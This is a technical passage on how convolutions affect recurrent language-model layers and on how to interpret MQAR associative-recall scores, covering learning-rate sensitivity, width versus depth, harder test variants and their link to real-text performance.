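Recurrent layers have a particular reason to convolve their keys. Without a convolution, the memory mostly learns to link each token with itself, as mlechner explains in *Flipping the Script*. LFM2's developers then concluded that convolutions do not need linear attention at all.

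Removing the built-in convolution hurts some recurrent designs more than others. In Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter models, Mamba-2 without it performed about as well as a much simpler recurrent design, while Gated DeltaNet hardly changed. Sieberling and colleagues found that a fixed convolution had a small effect on Gated DeltaNet at 0.3 billion parameters, lowering perplexity from 18.93 to 18.75. It reduced loss less than half as much as the same kind of convolution did in a Transformer of that size. Mamba-3 replaces the convolution with a step inside its recurrence, although according to *Mamba-3 Part 1* the two are not exactly interchangeable.

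## What a score on associative recall shows

Much of the evidence on attention, convolution and recurrence consists of MQAR scores from very small models. How much those scores prove depends on the details of the test and on whether they carry over to real text.

### A standard run

Most studies use the procedure of Arora and colleagues, sometimes with small changes. Half of the 8,192 symbols serve as keys and the other half as values. Each sequence has 64 to 512 tokens and starts with all the key-value pairs. Each key then appears once more at a random later position. The models have two layers, each with a sequence mixer and a feed-forward network, and the attention model has a single head. Researchers train each model on 100,000 sequences, going through them 64 times, and test it on 3,000 others. They repeat the training with four learning rates, which set the size of each update to the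 weights, and report the best test accuracy.

These choices can change the ranking. Ordinary attention needs two layers to learn the task, so a one-layer test would put Mamba ahead. Arora and colleagues modelled the positions of the queries on the distances between repeated word pairs in real text, so most queries come soon after the pairs. That makes the test more realistic, but it also helps models that can't look far back. For example, attention with a window of 32 tokens did well on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 16 pairs.

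Longer sequences usually contain more pairs, so a drop in accuracy could come from greater distances or from having more to store. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's version, going from 64 tokens to 512 raises the number of pairs from 4 to 64. The amount of training also varies. Arora and colleagues updated the weights after every 64 sequences for narrow models on short sequences, but after every 8 when the width or the length reached 512. On short sequences, the widest models therefore got eight times as many updates as the narrowest, which may make extra width look more useful than it is. At 512 tokens, all widths got the same number of updates.

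With 4 pairs, a score of 25% may involve no recall at all, since guessing among the listed values would do as well.

Reporting only the best result also hides how often training works. In some of Boesch and Wee's experiments, the random seed determined whether a run learned the task or stayed near chance. If one run in ten succeeds, the best of three will be a success 27% of the time, and a reader would then take the model to be reliable. If seven in ten succeed, the best of three will almost always look perfect. In such cases, Boesch and Wee report the share of successful runs, which is more informative than a maximum or an average.

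### Sensitivity to the learning rate

The four standard learning rates are 0.0001, 0.00046, 0.0022 and 0.01, each about 4.6 times the one before. A model that learns only within a range narrower than a factor of 4.6 can fail at all four, because that range can fall between two of them.

Okpekpe and Orvieto used more than 3,000 training runs, which took about 20,000 GPU hours, to check how often this happens. Attention did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and close to their best at a few, some of which fell between the four standard rates. With a finer search over learning rates, two-layer Mamba models solved the task on sequences much longer than the models' width, and other recurrent models also improved.

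This weakens the claim that a gated convolution must be as wide as the sequence is long. Arora and colleagues based that claim on the best of four learning rates, so some of the extra width may have made up for poor tuning. But their original comparison did not include Mamba, so Mamba's success doesn't directly refute the claim. Even with the finer search, Hyena scored far below attention at small widths. Better tuning on MQAR also does not change the limits that follow from a fixed-size memory, or the recall gap that Arora and colleagues measured on real text.

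Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that Transformers differ from recurrent models mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can represent. That is plausible for the tasks they used, where memory was not the constraint. But it can't hold for arbitrarily long lists, because a recurrent model's fixed-size memory eventually runs out.

They also looked for the cause of the instability. Adding positional encoding to the recurrent models made almost no difference. Mamba-2 was slightly more stable than Mamba, but only DeltaNet was nearly as stable as attention. They hypothesize that the decay in Mamba and Mamba-2 also shrinks the training signal from distant tokens. With a decay factor of 0.95 per token, only 0.6% of the signal remains after 100 tokens. DeltaNet has no decay, so the signal doesn't have to fade.

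A narrow range of workable learning rates is a disadvantage, since nobody can train a large language model dozens of times to find the right one. But Okpekpe and Orvieto did not test whether the same sensitivity appears in language modelling, and they name that test as the next step.

### Width and depth

Depth and width also affect attention and recurrent models differently. Attention needs a second layer, but further layers did not improve its results on MQAR. Recurrent models improve with width. On 256 tokens with 16 pairs, a one-layer Mamba solved the task at a width of 64, the smallest Okpekpe and Orvieto tried, while Hyena needed 1,024.

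They found the same pattern when models had to copy a string of tokens.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Researchers often match models by parameter count, but the result on copying depends on how they match them. Mamba seems unable to copy if they add layers, but copies perfectly if they widen it instead.

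Total memory doesn't explain the difference. If each channel has the same number of memory slots in both models, total memory is proportional to the number of layers times the width. On that assumption, the deeper Mamba had about 45% more memory than the wider one, yet it failed. Copying may require enough memory within a single layer, or the deeper model may be harder to train.

### Harder versions of the test

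The standard settings are too easy for newer models. In the MQAR experiments of Dowling and colleagues, all eight architectures scored above 99.9% at a width of 256 with 64 pairs to recall in 256 tokens. Boesch and Wee found that all their recurrent models solved every setting at a width of 128, and had to reduce the width to 32 to see differences.

The standard test leaves unused positions blank, so a model has little to ignore. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, use a harder variant from the work on Mamba-2 that fills those positions with random symbols. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, 256 pairs take up the first half, and 256 queries alternate with random symbols in the second. DART is a version of Mamba-2 that saves a summary of each block of text and lets later tokens use attention over the summaries. It scored 96% even at a width of 32, with a small memory per block, while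 Mamba-2 did much worse when either its width or its memory was small. Ordinary attention did well at larger widths but was unreliable in narrow models on long sequences.

A model can also be tested on far more pairs than it saw in training. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) replaces softmax attention with an exact lookup. Keys and queries become strings of 64 binary digits, and each query retrieves only the value vector at the latest position whose key is identical to it. A two-layer model trained on lists of 8 pairs (25 tokens) recalled values from lists of 4,096 pairs (12,289 tokens) almost perfectly.

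Ordinary attention did not learn Brösamle's task when trained directly on long lists. It needed a curriculum, meaning training that started with short lists and gradually lengthened them. Attention's reputation for solving recall easily therefore partly reflects the standard test, where it works across a wide range of learning rates. Small attention models can still fail when the lists get longer.

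Boesch and Wee's test has only four pairs, but distracting tokens make it harder. Two-layer attention solved it, while the recurrent models stayed at chance, about 2%, even with sequences of just 64 tokens. Too little memory probably doesn't explain the failure, because storing four values, each with 54 possibilities, takes only about 23 bits, and the models had a memory of 1,024 numbers.

The cause was the training, since varying the distance between the list and the query took the same architecture to 100%. Longer sequences needed more careful schedules. At 256 tokens, varying the distance at random failed in all nine runs, while increasing it gradually worked in four out of five. At 512 tokens, increasing it on a fixed timetable failed in all six runs, but increasing it only while the model's accuracy held up worked in all six.

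In their most difficult version, the distracting tokens include false pairs that reuse the listed keys with new values, and the model has to give the original value, so it can no longer succeed by storing whatever looks like a key. Two-layer recurrent models with a short convolution learned this in nine out of ten runs under the best schedule, but never learned it without the convolution.

### What a low score can mean

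A model may score badly because no weights would let it do the task, because training doesn't find weights that would, or because the researchers chose poor training settings. Telling these causes apart requires evidence beyond the score.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| No setting of the weights works | a proof, or a memory too small for the number of pairs |
| Training doesn't find a working setting | the model keeps its accuracy when it starts from a known solution, but fails from random weights |
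| Poor training settings | accuracy jumps with other learning rates, more data or a different schedule |

The last two overlap, since a good enough recipe might fix almost any failure to learn. It is easier to distinguish either one from a limit on representation, as one of Qian and colleagues' experiments shows. DART reads from its saved summaries with the same vector that Mamba-2 uses to read its ordinary memory. Qian and colleagues also trained a version that computes this vector with a separate matrix $W'$ instead of the shared matrix $W$. In all nine settings, the original scored at least 95.9% and the new version scored 0.00%. With 64 pairs, even random guessing among the listed values would give 1.6%. A limit on representation cannot explain this failure, because the new version could represent everything the original can by learning $W' = W$.

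In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained models of width 128 to recall 16 pairs, with 256 possible keys and 256 possible values. The Transformer reached 100% within 12 passes through the data, and Mamba reached 97.8% after 30. They take this small gap as a sign that Mamba can approximate recall but not fully implement it, and they build that into a general account of what each architecture can do. But Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Mamba solved lists of 16 pairs with half the width and 8,192 symbols, so the gap more likely comes from training than from the architecture.

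In the same experiment an LSTM scored 0.5%, about what guessing among all 256 values would give. It had not learned to limit its answers to the 16 values in the list, since choosing among those at random would have given about 6%. Storing the 16 values takes only 128 bits, so a shortage of memory is again unlikely to explain the low score.

### What a high score can mean

A high score can come from a general lookup method or from a shortcut that happens to work on the test. One check is to change the sequence in a way that affects only true recall, as Boesch and Wee did by shuffling the values. Another is to test far outside the training range. Brösamle's result on 4,096 pairs would be very hard to get with a rule that works only on short lists, and that model's attention weights also show the familiar two-layer circuit.

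Even models that have learned to recall can follow different rules, and a test with unique keys can't distinguish these rules. In Brösamle's training data, every key occurred once in the list. On lists that repeated a key with different values, the exact-lookup model gave the latest value, while softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet spread their probability over the alternatives.

A long test can also be easier than its length suggests. One needle-in-a-haystack test hides a number in the same text repeated many times. Brösamle points out that the exact-lookup model stores one entry per distinct key, so each repetition overwrites the same entries, and after a few repetitions the memory stops changing. If the model finds the number then, it will find it at any greater length, so a perfect score at 16,000 tokens doesn't show that it can find the number in 16,000 tokens of varied text.

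### Does the score predict the quality of a language model?

The broadest evidence that scores on small synthetic tasks can predict language modeling performance comes from *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). They scored architectures on a set of these tasks, called MAD, and trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures with better MAD scores tended to have lower perplexity for the same amount of computation. But MAD also includes tasks such as compression and memorization, so the result is stronger evidence for using varied tests than for using recall alone.

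Some improvements found with MQAR have carried over to real text. Adding a little attention to a gated convolution helped on MQAR and closed most of the perplexity gap in Arora and colleagues' language models. DART's improvement carried over only partly. Qian and colleagues trained DART and Mamba-2 on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. Each pair in the table gives the result for Mamba-2 and then for DART. DART has up to 3% more parameters.

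| Mamba-2's size | Perplexity on the Pile | Finding facts in web pages | Finding facts in regulatory documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 12.36 → 12.25 | 17% → 35% | 15% → 20% |
| 370 million | 10.18 → 10.10 | 33% → 47% | 17% → 31% |
| 780 million | 9.19 → 9.20 | 40% → 57% | 17% → 29% |

The gain on MQAR correctly predicted that DART would be better at finding facts in a document. It did not predict perplexity, which hardly changed, as one would expect when few tokens depend on recall. It also did not predict how DART would compare with attention. Small attention models had been less reliable than DART on MQAR, but three Pythia models of roughly similar size, which use ordinary attention, all beat DART on web pages, scoring 51%, 69% and 69%.

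Comparisons between many architectures show a weaker link. Dowling and colleagues tested largely the same designs on MQAR and on Wikipedia text. These designs include Palimpsa, another recurrent model that tracks uncertainty. The MQAR column shows results for 256 pairs in 1,024 tokens at a width of 256.

| Model | MQAR | Accuracy on AR hits in real text |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Layer (in Gated DeltaNet) | 94% | 60% |
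| RWKV-7 | 94% | 61% |
| MesaNet | 93% | 53% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 84% | 46% |
| Palimpsa | 81% | 56% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 61% | 60% |
| Attention | 59% | 74% |

Attention came last on MQAR but was by far the best at recall in real text. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The rank correlation between MQAR and real-text recall is about −0.2, or 0.2 without attention. It is about zero between MQAR and overall perplexity on the same text, counting lower perplexity as better.

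Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the comparison puts attention at a disadvantage. The models trained on MQAR sequences of at most 256 tokens, whereas on real text they trained on windows of 2,048. The MQAR test at 1,024 tokens therefore also measured length generalization, which is difficult for attention with rotary encoding. Testing at 256 tokens would be fairer but would barely separate the models, since attention scored 99.97% at that length and all the others scored within 0.1 percentage points of it. For models like these, the test is either too easy to tell them apart or, at longer lengths, measures something besides recall.

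Large differences on MQAR can also shrink on real text. At a width of 128, replacing the memory update in Gated DeltaNet with a Bayesian Layer raised the MQAR score from 42% to 69%. In the language models, the same change raised accuracy on AR hits from 58.7% to 60.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs.

Brösamle's models show the widest gap between recall scores and language modeling performance. The exact-lookup design was almost perfect on 4,096 random pairs, but as a language model it only matched softmax Transformers slightly more than half its size, and it was clearly worse than they were at completing rare word pairs that had appeared earlier in the text. It made better use of distant pairs than Gated DeltaNet, as its score on long lists would suggest. In the largest model, with 834 million parameters, about 10% of the heads never found a match. When Brösamle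 trained a 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text, its overall loss improved, but its recall of rare pairs got worse at every distance.
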